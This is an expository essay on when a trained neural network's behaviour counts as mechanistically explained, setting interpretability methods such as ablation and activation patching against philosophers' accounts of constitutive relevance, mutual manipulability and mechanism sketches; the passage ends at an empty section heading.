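# Standards for when a trained network's behavior has been mechanistically explained

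## Designed machines, trained networks and mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behavior by finding the parts and processes inside it that produce that behavior. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a very large number of simple arithmetical steps. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field's guiding belief is that these networks have a mechanistic description that people can understand. Even if they do, it is still an open question whether any particular description is good enough to count as an explanation. Philosophers of science have worked on that question since the 1990s, mainly with cells and brains in mind. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*,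 Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability researchers need philosophers as lasting partners in clarifying their concepts.

The question of when a behavior has been explained hardly comes up for a machine that somebody designed. An old household thermostat contains a strip of two metals, which bends as the room cools until it closes an electrical contact and turns on the heating. The maker's drawings show the strip, the contact and the dial, with the purpose of each. An engineer can also use the drawings to tell which description of the device is the right one. A thermostat clicks and slightly warms the wall behind it, but the engineer can explain the thermostat without explaining these effects. If the strip sticks, the drawings are a reason to call this a fault rather than just another thing that strips do.

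Nobody has drawings of this kind for a trained neural network.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four of them for "Colosseum". It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token's position is the residual stream. Every layer adds something to it, in two steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the arithmetic, which looks like this if h is the stream on entering a layer and one leaves out a rescaling step:

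h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the components so far have added.

The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from earlier positions to later ones, never the reverse. It computes a "query" vector and a "key" vector for each position, and the better the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the more the head copies from the earlier position to the later one. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, usually producing a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the block's neurons. After the last layer, the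 network converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores at the final position determine the next token.

A network's weights are the numbers in its matrices, and after training they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the vectors it computes from a particular input.

Training sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. The training program gives the network a piece of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the predictions better. It adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, then repeats the process with more text a huge number of times. No one decides that one head should deal with landmarks or that some neuron should keep track of quotation marks.

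People choose much about a network before training it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, list the number of layers and neurons, the connections between them, the nonlinear function, the measure of error and the learning procedure. An attention head is a designed part in the sense that people decided to include heads and how a head calculates. They did not decide what a given head contributes to the finished network. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

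### Knowing all the wiring

Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and record every activation on any input. No physiologist has such access to a brain. Even with all this information, there is still more to discover, as a very small example shows.

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, and a single neuron. The neuron computes a − b, and passes the result on if it is positive and zero if it is not. The output is the neuron's value plus b. That is all the wiring there is. A reader who has just taken it in may still be unable to say what the network does, which is to give the larger of the two numbers. (If a is larger, the neuron passes on a − b, and adding b gives a. Otherwise the neuron gives zero and only b remains.)

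If the inputs are only ever 0 or 1, the same wiring is a logical OR, with output 1 whenever at least one input is 1. If b is never smaller than a, the neuron stays at zero and the network just copies b. The weights are identical in all three cases. For a designed circuit, one could look up whether the engineer wanted a maximum, an OR gate or a copier. A trained network has no such design intention to look up, so the answer depends on which inputs and which behavior one set out to explain.

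With one neuron the gap closes after a minute's thought. It took rather longer for a group of neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. This group has about 50,000 weights, all of them legible from the start, and yet the researchers who studied it, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, needed a long investigation before they could state in a few English sentences what those weights do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises a related worry about ordinary circuit boards: one can know the parts and how they connect and still miss the dynamics of their interaction. (Neuroscientists who tried their own methods on a microprocessor ran into trouble of this sort.)

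### Mechanism and phenomenon, circuit and feature

Among the many definitions of a mechanism that philosophers have offered, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal one that most philosophers now accept. A mechanism consists of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. The encyclopedia's example is the greenhouse effect, in which the parts are the sun, the Earth's surface and the gases of the atmosphere. The sun emits visible and ultraviolet light, which passes through the gases and warms the surface. The surface then emits infrared, which the gases absorb. The organization matters as much as the parts do, since the gases have to lie between the surface and space.

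A phenomenon is the behavior to be explained, and is best stated as what the system does from given starting conditions to given results. A network has a mechanism only for a particular phenomenon, just as a liver has mechanisms only for the various things it does. The phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. "Gives the larger of any two numbers" and "gives 1 if either input is 1" are different phenomena even when the same neuron produces both.

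The word "organized" excludes heaps. A sandpile's mass is the sum of the masses of its grains, and swapping two grains changes nothing, whereas the parts of a clock have to be in the right places and move in the right order. The residual stream is also a sum, but what each component adds to it depends on what earlier components have already added, so their order matters.

Asking for a mechanism can also mean asking either how a capacity came about or how it works now. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the answers etiological and constitutive explanations, respectively. For a network, an etiological explanation would describe how training produced a behavior, and a constitutive one would describe which parts produce it when the trained network runs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* points out that interpretability researchers have mostly pursued constitutive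 explanations. Neither kind is the same as prediction, since a falling barometer allows a good forecast of a storm without explaining it.

The terms "circuit" and "feature" come from interpretability researchers. A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computation, meaning a subset of its components and the connections between them, that researchers say produces a given behavior. A circuit is best thought of as a proposed description of a mechanism, which may be wrong. A feature is a direction or other pattern in a network's activations that researchers say represents something, such as the color blue. Researchers turned to such patterns because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues set a stricter condition, under which a feature must predict the presence of the thing and also causally affect how the network expresses it. They warn that many extracted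 features may fail the causal requirement.

### Carrying one prompt through an experiment

Causal claims need interventions, which are easy to perform on a network. The oldest kind is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a component's activation with another value while the network runs and looks at what is lost. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on some other input ("resampling"). In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) find the average slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for a component that may never output it. They prefer resampling to either, partly because it tends to keep the network closer to its normal states.

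Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another to see what changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study of a browser tool for such experiments, works through an example on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The network first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and the program saves its activations. The network then completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". In a third run, the program uses the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 it replaces the vector at the last of the four tokens of "Colosseum" with the layer-20 vector saved at "Tower". The rest of the calculation goes ahead as usual, and the network now outputs "Paris".

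The answer forms at the last token, "of", which the patch did not touch. Information from "Colosseum" can reach that position only through attention heads, and since the patch came at layer 20, only through heads in later layers. Some of those heads must therefore have carried information that changed the answer.

When Lincroft and colleagues applied the network's own final conversion step to the vector at "Tower", "France" came out first and "Paris" third. The patch may therefore have moved the city, but it may equally have moved the identity of the landmark, with later layers supplying the city. A version of the prompt ending in "in the country of" would help to tell these apart. Lincroft and colleagues note that the patch shows this one activation was enough to change the answer in this prompt, but not whether the network also holds the information elsewhere or whether the same place matters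 for other pairs of landmarks. To test that, researchers repeat the patch across layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

They also need a number. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a set of components S on an input x as

effect = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with the activations of S replaced)

where M is some measure of the output, such as the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris".

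The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda that also uses the Colosseum, patching from a prompt about the Louvre finds the places that process the landmark, while patching from the same sentence in Italian finds the places that track the language. The experiment cannot detect anything the two prompts have in common. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the answer to both prompts is a city, so the components that represent this requirement would not show up, however much the answer depends on them.

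The direction in which activations are copied also matters. A researcher can copy them from a run with the behavior into a run without it and see which ones restore it, or copy them the other way and see which ones break it (the same as resampled ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not mirror images, and the small network from before shows why. When both inputs are 1, the OR gate outputs 1, and it still does if either a or b alone is set to zero, so these tests suggest that neither input matters. But when both start at zero, restoring either one changes the output to 1. With an AND gate, breaking either input stops the behavior, while restoring only one has no effect. Real networks contain both kinds of arrangement, so a researcher who tests in only one direction can easily miss parts.

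### The norms of the life sciences

Kästner and Crook argue that sufficiently complex networks are best studied the way biologists study organisms. They reason that nobody can test a network on every input it may receive, so confidence about new inputs has to come from knowing how the network works, and most explanation methods show only which parts of an input mattered in a single case. Their example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text, which classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a label reading "phone" stuck on it. A method that highlights the label as the important part of the picture is correct but does not help much. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake unsurprising.

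Nobody wrote down how a trained network is organized, so its organization has to be discovered. The life sciences have long experience with discovering the organization of things that nobody designed. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024; latest version 2026), a paper on explainable AI, makes much the same case and describes the procedure in three steps. Decomposition breaks the behavior into simpler operations, localization assigns these operations to parts, and recomposition puts the parts back together to see whether they produce the behavior.

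Both papers take the curve detectors as their model case. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues sorted the neurons in the first five convolutional layers of InceptionV1 into families by what they respond to, and traced the weights backward from the curve detectors to the input. They used artificial images to rule out the possibility that the neurons were detecting a few particular curved objects. Finally, they set the weights of a blank network by hand according to their account, and its responses closely resembled the original's. Kästner and Crook consider this last step a severe test, one that a false account would probably have failed. That seems right about the whole investigation but too strong for the last step alone, because different wirings can compute the same thing. For example, the little network would also give the larger number if its neuron computed b − a and the output added a. The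 similar responses show that the proposed algorithm is sufficient, but the evidence that InceptionV1 itself works this way comes from the traced weights.

One might object that biologists do not understand the brain either, so their methods may not be worth copying. Kästner and Crook reply that networks are much easier to study, because researchers know all the weights and can run any experiment they like with full precision. The freedom to experiment matters more than knowing the weights, since the wiring alone reveals so little. Another worry is that networks may not divide into parts with separate jobs. Kästner and Crook answer that divisibility comes in degrees and that researchers can only find out how far a network divides by trying. That is reasonable, but it means the biological approach is not guaranteed to succeed.

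Rabiza considers a deeper objection. On a strict view, a mechanistic explanation must specify the relevant parts at every level, down to the structures that carry out the work. But a neural network is a piece of mathematics. The computer that runs it multiplies matrices and almost never has a physical component that corresponds to a given neuron. So a network may be only an abstract computation rather than a mechanism, and its "parts" may be metaphorical.

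Rabiza first accepts that an account of a network leaves out the hardware, and classes it as a mechanism sketch, a description with deliberate gaps. The missing details do not matter for most purposes, but they can, for instance when someone runs a large model on a phone. Rabiza's second reply borrows a comparison with Turing machines from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with a tape and a device that reads and writes on it. We can see without building one that its parts have functions and that their organized activity explains what it computes. A network defined by mathematics can have a functional mechanism in the same sense.

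The objection also loses some of its force once a network is running. When a program overwrites the vector at layer 20, electrical charges change in a memory chip and a different word appears on the screen. That is an ordinary causal process, whatever one thinks of the mathematics on paper. The comparison with a Turing machine is limited, however, because Turing stated what the tape is for. People specified how a trained network's heads and layers calculate, and they chose a training goal, but they never assigned functions to the circuits and features that interpretability researchers now describe. The comparison shows that these circuits and features could be parts of a mechanism, but experiments are needed to determine whether they are.

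## When a part belongs to a mechanism

Philosophers of biology have worked out in some detail what experiments of this kind would have to show. Their discussion starts from Wesley Salmon's 1984 distinction between etiological and constitutive explanations. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the etiological explanation for why a balloon swells is that its temperature rose, and the constitutive explanation is that the molecules inside it now move faster on average and push harder on the rubber. Salmon concentrated on past causes and wrote very little about inner workings.

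Both kinds of explanation need a rule about what to leave out. Constitutive relevance is the relation between a phenomenon and the parts and activities that belong to its mechanism. *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* (Couch, 2011) uses the human eye as an example. Waste products floating inside the eye are spatially part of it, but they do nothing to help anyone tell colors apart. The lens focuses light, but an account of how the eye turns light into nerve signals can omit it, because the receptors in the retina do the converting. For this conversion, the receptors are constitutively relevant, while the lens and the waste products are not.

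A part can be active during a phenomenon without belonging to its mechanism. For example, blood flow in the brain increases whenever people do mental tasks. But according to the philosopher Carl Craver, people could still do the tasks if this increase were prevented, so it is not part of the mechanism.

### Mutual manipulability

Craver made this argument in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), which contains the first explicit criterion for constitutive relevance. Neuroscientists, Craver observed, work in two directions. They interfere with a part and watch the whole, and they set the whole going and watch the part. Mutual manipulability combines the two. To establish that what a part X does is relevant to what a system S does, it is enough to show three things:

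1. X is a part of S.
2. Some change to what X does changes what S does.
3. Some change to what S does changes what X does.

The changes have to be "ideal interventions", an idea Craver took from James Woodward's theory of causation. An ideal intervention on X with respect to Y can affect Y only by changing X. If a drug meant to silence a neuron also paralyzes the muscles, the animal's stillness is not evidence of what the neuron does.

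Couch illustrates the criterion with the pupil and the eye's control of brightness. Researchers could use eye drops to stop the pupil from adjusting and see whether the eye still controls brightness. Then they could block the light entering the eye and see whether the pupil responds.

Craver offered mutual manipulability as a sufficient condition and not as a necessary one. A part that passes is relevant, but a part that fails may be relevant too. Craver added a separate rule for irrelevance. If B means that changing the part changes the whole, and T means that changing the whole changes the part, the two rules are:

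B and T → relevant

not B and not T → irrelevant

When only one of B and T holds, the rules don't settle whether the part belongs to the mechanism. Critics have often read Craver as offering a full definition, which would rule out any part that fails either test. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that this reading misplaces a "not", and they are right about the wording. But the critics have a point about how Craver used the idea. In the blood-flow case, which Baumgartner and Casini (2025) cite in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, doing the task changes the flow, so T holds and only B fails. The stated rules leave that case undecided, yet Craver ruled the blood flow out.

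### The objection about wholes and parts

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) make a more damaging criticism of the third condition in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*. They argue that nobody can carry out an ideal intervention on a whole with respect to its own parts. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists of these events: certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure inside them drops, and their tissue collapses.

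Suppose that someone touches the leaf, intending to change the folding and see what happens to the potassium. The folding cannot change unless something in the cells changes too, since the folding consists of what the cells do. (Philosophers say that the folding "supervenes" on the cells' behavior.) So the touch is a cause both of the folding and of some change in the cells. There are only three ways to arrange this:

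- The touch causes the folding, which causes the change in the cells.
- The touch causes the change in the cells, which causes the folding.
- The touch causes both, along separate routes.

The first two arrangements require a whole and its part to cause one another. Most philosophers in this debate reject that, because a cause must be distinct from its effect. For example, saying a whole sentence does not cause someone to say its first half. In the remaining arrangement, with separate routes, the touch reaches the cells without going through the folding, which an ideal intervention must not do. The argument does not depend on any detail of the Mimosa, so it applies to every mechanism. If mutual manipulability were a full definition of what makes something a constituent, no phenomenon would have any constituents.

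One could avoid the problem by accepting that wholes and parts do cause each other. Bert Leuridan has defended this view, but it implies instantaneous causal loops in every mechanism, and few have adopted it. Prychitko (2019), in *The Causal Situationist Account of Constitutive Relevance*, describes the problem as how to hold three of Craver's claims together: that experiments across levels establish relevance, that these experiments are interventions, and that wholes and their components do not cause one another. Kistler (2025) notes in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* that the controversy is about how to interpret the experiments, which were never themselves in doubt.

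### Three experiments on a worm

Craver and colleagues accept that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its parts. Their answer is that experimenters were never doing so. They treat a phenomenon as a process that runs from an input to an output:

input → what the parts do → output

An experimenter who "sets the whole going" intervenes only on the input. The input comes before the parts act and is not made of them, so it can be an ordinary cause of what they do.

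The main example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. Biologists have mapped all of its neurons and their connections to each other and to the muscles. The touch excites sensory neurons, including ALML, and the signal travels through other neurons to the motor neurons and muscles that move the worm backward. The input is the touch and the output is the backward movement. Is the firing of ALML part of the mechanism?

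Craver and colleagues give four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a yes. They call the whole set matched interlevel experiments.

- Inhibition: when experimenters supply the input while preventing or inhibiting the part's activity, the output changes or does not occur.
- Stimulation: when experimenters stimulate the part's activity, the output occurs.
- Recording: when experimenters supply the input and the output occurs, they also detect the part's activity.
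- Matching: the activity that they inhibit or stimulate is of the same kind as the activity that they record, and falls within an overlapping range of values.

In the inhibition experiment, a researcher silences the neuron ALML and taps the worm's head. If the worm no longer backs up, it needs ALML to respond. But silencing a neuron that kept the muscles working and had nothing to do with touch would have the same result.

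In the stimulation experiment, the researcher passes a current into ALML without tapping the worm, and the worm backs up. This shows that ALML's firing causes the worm to back up, but not that touch ever produces backing up in this way. The neuron could belong to a separate escape response, such as one to a smell.

In the recording experiment, the researcher taps the head and measures ALML while the worm reverses. If the neuron fires, the tap has caused it to fire. People often call such experiments merely correlational, which Craver and colleagues consider a half-truth because the experimenter produces the tap. Still, the firing might be a side effect that doesn't contribute to the reversal, like the changes in blood flow. The other two experiments rule this out, while the recording shows that the tap affects the neuron.

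The matching condition is needed because a word like "activated" can describe different patterns of firing. Suppose a tap makes a neuron in a worm fire in rhythmic bursts. An experimenter then "activates" the same neuron with a steady train of 80 pulses a second, and the worm turns. The tap never produces a steady train, so we still don't know what the bursts do.

Two causal links can also fail to form a chain because the first has too small an effect to trigger the second. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and extremely fast firing can kill ALML, but no amount of brushing will kill it. Baumgartner and Casini describe a medical case of the same form. A drug lowers testosterone, and hair grows if testosterone falls below a certain threshold. If the drug can never lower testosterone that far, both causal links are real, but the drug doesn't make the patient's hair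 grow.

Craver and colleagues admit that the condition is vague because they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or how far their ranges must overlap. In practice, it still suggests recording the neuron during a natural response first, then stimulating it with the recorded pattern. The condition will also matter for trained networks, where ablation and activation patching play roughly the roles of inhibition and stimulation.

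### Causal betweenness

Couch had complained that researchers could use Craver's original criterion to find out whether a part is relevant, but that it didn't define relevance. Craver agreed that the criterion was only about evidence. The 2021 paper proposes that constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, which means that a part's activity belongs to the mechanism if the input helps to produce that activity and the activity helps to produce the output.

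The idea of one event lying causally between two others is older. Hans Reichenbach tried to define it with probabilities in 1956. Roughly, B lies between A and C if

P(C | B) > P(C | A) and P(C | A and B) = P(C | B)

In words, C is more likely given B than given A, and once B has happened, A makes no further difference. Salmon objected that a step can lead to an outcome even though it made that outcome less likely, as when a shot hits the referee's head and deflects into the goal. Craver and colleagues therefore require an actual process that leads from A to B and from B to C. They leave open what makes a process productive.

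Baumgartner and Casini find betweenness ambiguous. If it means only that some causal path runs from input to output through the part, then the recording experiment plus either of the other two experiments would establish it, and matching would be unnecessary. If it means that influence can travel all the way from input to output through the part on a single occasion, matching makes sense, but the four conditions are not quite sufficient. They show this with a small set of equations, which can be illustrated with an imaginary worm.

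A hypothetical worm has two neurons, M and N, and a tap always makes M fire. On Monday, N is already firing, and the worm backs up only if both neurons fire, so silencing N stops the response to a tap. On Tuesday, N is quiet and a tap doesn't make it fire, but the worm backs up if an experimenter makes N fire. On Wednesday, a tap does make N fire, but only M affects the movement. If a researcher did the inhibition experiment on Monday, the stimulation on Tuesday and the recording on Wednesday, N would pass all three tests, and its firing would match across them, even though a tap doesn't move the worm through N on any of the three days.

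The example is contrived, but the problem is a real risk when different laboratories run the three experiments under different conditions. It looks fixable. Baumgartner and Casini point to an existing test, in which the experimenter keeps the background stable, blocks the other route and checks whether the input still affects the output. Running all three experiments against the same background would be enough to avoid the problem in this example.

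Another complaint is that betweenness makes constitutive explanation just another kind of causal explanation. *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation* (Weinberger 2017) had already made this point about earlier accounts that treat components as causal intermediaries. Kistler adds that the resulting model is flat, because it contains a chain of causes but nothing that represents the whole or connects one level to the next. The model also fits a single chain best, whereas in the real worm several sensory neurons respond to a harsh touch in parallel. These problems are serious for anyone who wants a theory of levels, but they matter less to someone who only wants to know whether ALML helps to turn a tap into a movement, since the experiments bear on that question either way.

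### The bracket and the second kidney

Craver and colleagues state that a part can belong to a mechanism and still fail their test, and they describe two kinds of parts that do.

One kind of part, the standing condition, does its job by staying the same. In a bicycle, pressing the pedals turns a spindle, which drives the bicycle forward. The spindle passes the test, since one can stop it, turn it directly or watch it turn while somebody pedals. It sits in the bottom bracket, a fitting in the frame that holds it in place and lets it rotate. The bracket passes the inhibition experiment, because pedaling doesn't move the bicycle without it. But nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, and pedaling does not change it. Craver and colleagues think that every mechanism contains parts like this. In the worm, for example, a tap does not alter the structure of the molecules that carry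 signals between neurons.

Craver and colleagues say that the bracket is causally *between* the pedaling and the movement because it takes part in an event that comes between them. Baumgartner and Casini answer that the same is true of gravity and of friction with the road, which nobody would list among the parts of a bicycle's mechanism. Requiring X to be a part of S would exclude gravity and keep the bracket, but Craver and colleagues had dropped that requirement and counted this as a benefit of the new version. The objection seems right, and the simplest remedy may be to bring the requirement back for standing conditions alone. The objection does not affect the test itself, which was never meant to pick out standing conditions.

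Redundant parts are the other kind. A person's two kidneys normally both work, but either can keep the concentration of the blood plasma steady without the other. If a surgeon removes either one, the other compensates, and the inhibition experiment shows no change unless the body is under real strain. Someone who relied only on the two experiments, one on each kidney, would conclude that neither kidney regulates the blood. The OR gate in the previous section behaves the same way when both of its inputs are 1.

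Passing the test is therefore evidence that a part is relevant, but failing it is not comparable evidence that the part is irrelevant. Baumgartner and Casini regard this as a step backward, because Craver originally aimed to tell good explanations from bad ones by whether they contain all and only the relevant components (an idea philosophers call Salmon-completeness). Matched experiments can support adding parts to an explanation one at a time, but they give no grounds for removing any. Craver and colleagues do mention other evidence, such as timing, correlations and anatomy. For example, a neuron that fires only after the worm has started to move did not start the movement.

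### The regularity account

Couch and Jens Harbecke instead judge a part's relevance by starting with sets of parts that are enough to produce the phenomenon, then asking which parts each set needs to produce it.

The idea comes from J. L. Mackie's theory of causation. Suppose a short circuit starts a house fire. The short circuit was not enough by itself, because the fire also needed oxygen and something to burn. Together these conditions were sufficient for the fire, but without the short circuit the others would not have been. The combination was not necessary, since a fallen lantern could have burned the house down too. Mackie called the short circuit an "inus" condition, meaning an *i*nsufficient but *n*on-redundant part of an *u*nnecessary but *s*ufficient condition.

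Couch applies this to parts. Suppose a structure made of A, B, C and D has some capacity. If A, B and C, suitably organized, are sufficient for the capacity on a given occasion, and no two of them would be, then each of the three is a relevant component. D is not, because the capacity is there with or without it. Couch also uses a different kind of sufficiency. A short circuit comes before the fire it causes, whereas a mechanism and its capacity are present at the same time, and the mechanism's presence guarantees the capacity.

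The inus idea handles redundancy better. Let R be everything besides the kidneys that the body needs to regulate its plasma. R plus the left kidney is sufficient, and so is R plus the right kidney, but neither set is sufficient if any member is removed. Each kidney is therefore a necessary member of a sufficient set, even though the body can manage with only one. Waste products belong to no such set. Craver and colleagues themselves say that the inus idea may help with redundant mechanisms.

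Couch's own reply about the second kidney is narrower. Couch treats the phenomenon as the particular amount of blood that one kidney filtered on one occasion. The kidney that did the filtering was necessary for that, whatever the other could have done. This is true, but the reply depends on describing the phenomenon so that only one kidney could have produced it. The comparison of sets also covers the regulation that both kidneys achieve together.

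A researcher who suspects that two parts back each other up can disable one and then test the other. With one kidney already disabled, for example, removing the other does make a difference. But nobody knows in advance which parts back each other up, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten candidate parts, each either working or not, give 1,024 combinations.

Harbecke's method for finding components faces a version of this problem. It rests on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares cases that are alike except for one factor. According to *Constitutive inference and the problem of a complete variation of factors* (2018), the method needs a complete variation of the factors under study, which is often impossible when some of them are constituents of others. The chapter proposes working with "slices" of a mechanism to get around this.

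Regularities alone also don't distinguish components from side effects. If blood flow in some region of the brain rose during one mental task and at no other time, the rise would be a perfect sign of the task, and so sufficient for it in a weak sense. Couch can exclude the rise because it does not guarantee the task in the way that a mechanism guarantees its capacity. But finding out whether something guarantees the task or is only a sign of it requires intervening. The regularity account is therefore less of a rival to matched experiments than it first appears, because it is a proposal about what relevance is, and the experiments are a way of finding it.

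Baumgartner and Casini's own theory also uses minimal sets. They object to mutual manipulability because nobody can change a whole without changing some of its constituents, and they use this same fact to define constituents. A phenomenon's constituents are the members of a minimal set of its parts such that every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one member. This must remain true however many further causes researchers consider. Both kidneys qualify, though perhaps as members of different sets. The bottom bracket does not, because pedaling moves the bicycle without affecting the bracket.

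Unlike matched experiments, this theory gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a part to belong to a mechanism, so it can in principle exclude parts. But exclusion is never final in practice, because a part missing from one set may still belong to another. Baumgartner and Casini accept that only a long, unsuccessful search for a set that includes the part can support the conclusion that it is irrelevant.

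## How much detail is enough, and at which level

Experiments like those on the worm can show that a neuron belongs to a mechanism, but they do not determine how much an explanation must include about that neuron, or whether it should describe neurons rather than the molecules inside them or the brain region around them. A description that lets us predict a behavior but leaves out how the behavior comes about fails completely as an explanation.

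### Summaries that predict

Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths, in nanometers, of some of the light that hydrogen emits:

wavelength = 364.56 × n² / (n² − 4)

For n = 3, Balmer's formula gives a wavelength of about 656 nanometers, which matches hydrogen's red line. The formula is accurate, but it doesn't describe what happens inside a hydrogen atom. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) groups it with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicts where the planets will appear in the night sky but does not explain why they move.

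Craver calls a model phenomenal if it describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs, and whatever modulates them, but not the mechanism's relevant internal causes. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) uses this definition, which Craver and David Kaplan gave in 2020.

Some philosophers have objected that this standard would make the ideal gas law useless as an explanation. Siegel and Craver answer that it depends on what one wants to explain. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The law, pV = nRT, helps explain the pop because the temperature affected the volume. But it can't explain why gases expand when heated, since that is just what it states. Similarly, an accurate formula for how a trained network's answers depend on the prompt could help explain why one prompt got a wrong answer, but not why the network follows the formula.

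Craver argues that knowing the inner workings is more useful than accurate prediction alone, because it lets people know when a regularity will break down. Craver accepts that historical examples can't refute the view that accurate prediction is all the explanation anyone needs. As indirect evidence for the argument, Craver cites experiments in which the psychologist Daniel Povinelli gave chimpanzees a stick and a clear tube containing a peanut next to a small trap in the floor. Three of seven learned which end to push from. Povinelli then turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless, and they kept choosing the same end as carefully as before, so they had apparently learned a rule without learning what the trap did.

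### Sketches and how-possibly accounts

Mechanism sketches fall between a phenomenal model and a full description. They describe some parts and leave gaps. A question mark in a diagram makes a gap visible. Craver worries more about filler terms such as "encode", "process", "activate" and "represent", which name a job without specifying what does it or how. These terms are harmless as long as everyone remembers that they are placeholders. "This attention head encodes the subject of the sentence" is a sketch until somebody can state what pattern the head writes and which later components use it.

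A detailed account can also describe the wrong mechanism. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but people don't multiply that way. Craver calls a description of parts that could produce the phenomenon a how-possibly model, and a description of the parts that do produce it a how-actually model. Adding detail makes a sketch more complete, but only evidence about the system itself can establish that a how-possibly model is also a how-actually one.

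### The Hodgkin and Huxley equations

Craver's main case is the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a neuron. At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During the pulse the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and falls back below its resting value, and for a while afterward the cell is harder to excite. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of this in 1952. Its central equation gives the total current I across the membrane:

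I = C·dV/dt + gK·n⁴·(V − VK) + gNa·m³h·(V − VNa) + gL·(V − VL)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the others are the currents of potassium, sodium and a mixture of other ions. V is the voltage, measured from rest. Each g is the membrane's maximum conductance for that ion, and VK, VNa and VL are the voltages at which the ions have no net flow. The variables n, m and h change with voltage and time, and determine how much of the maximum conductance is available.

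Hodgkin and Huxley used their equation to derive many features of the nerve pulse, including its shape, height, threshold and speed, and won a Nobel Prize. But they denied having explained the pulse. In a passage that Craver quotes, they wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had tentatively imagined.

In that mechanism, sodium can pass through the membrane once three "activation" particles have moved into position and no "inactivation" particle is in the way. If m is the probability that any one activation particle has moved into position, and h is the probability that nothing is blocking, then m³h is the probability that sodium can pass. Hodgkin and Huxley could have described the sodium current with a single variable, but they used two because that made the curves easier to fit. With another choice, the equation would have suggested different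 particles, or none, so it does not establish that there are four.

Over the next decade, Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong, among others, proposed that ions cross the membrane through protein pores with gates, which they called channels. Hille later recalled that at the annual meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel", then a filler term, to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. Biochemists have since isolated the channel proteins and worked out much of how they open and close, and Craver holds that only these discoveries explained the action potential.

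Craver does grant that the equations were a partial explanation when combined with what Hodgkin and Huxley already knew, which was that the membrane's permeability changes and that the resulting flow of ions produces the pulse. But Hodgkin and Huxley could not explain how the membrane changes its permeability. Parts of the equations turned out to resemble features of real channels, which Craver attributes to luck. That seems a little harsh, because a good fit to the timing of the currents narrows down what could produce them. But nobody in 1952 could have known which parts of the fit to trust.

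### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

In 2011 Kaplan and Craver turned this distinction into a requirement, which they called model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw put it roughly this way in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*: the variables in an explanation must map onto working parts of a mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must map onto causal connections.

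The second half is needed because an equation does not show what causes what. For example, one can calculate a pendulum's period from its length or its length from its period, but only the length is a cause. In the Hodgkin and Huxley model, the currents and the voltage corresponded to things physiologists could measure and change, but the variables n, m and h did not yet correspond to anything anyone had found.

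Siegel and Craver stress that 3M is a weak requirement. A model must reveal some details of the mechanism but not all of them, and 3M does not imply that a model with more details explains more. A formula fitted to a network's outputs would fail, while a circuit diagram with one correctly described head and a dozen components marked unknown would pass. 3M therefore separates explanations from summaries, but we need another norm to judge how good an explanation is.

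### Relevant detail

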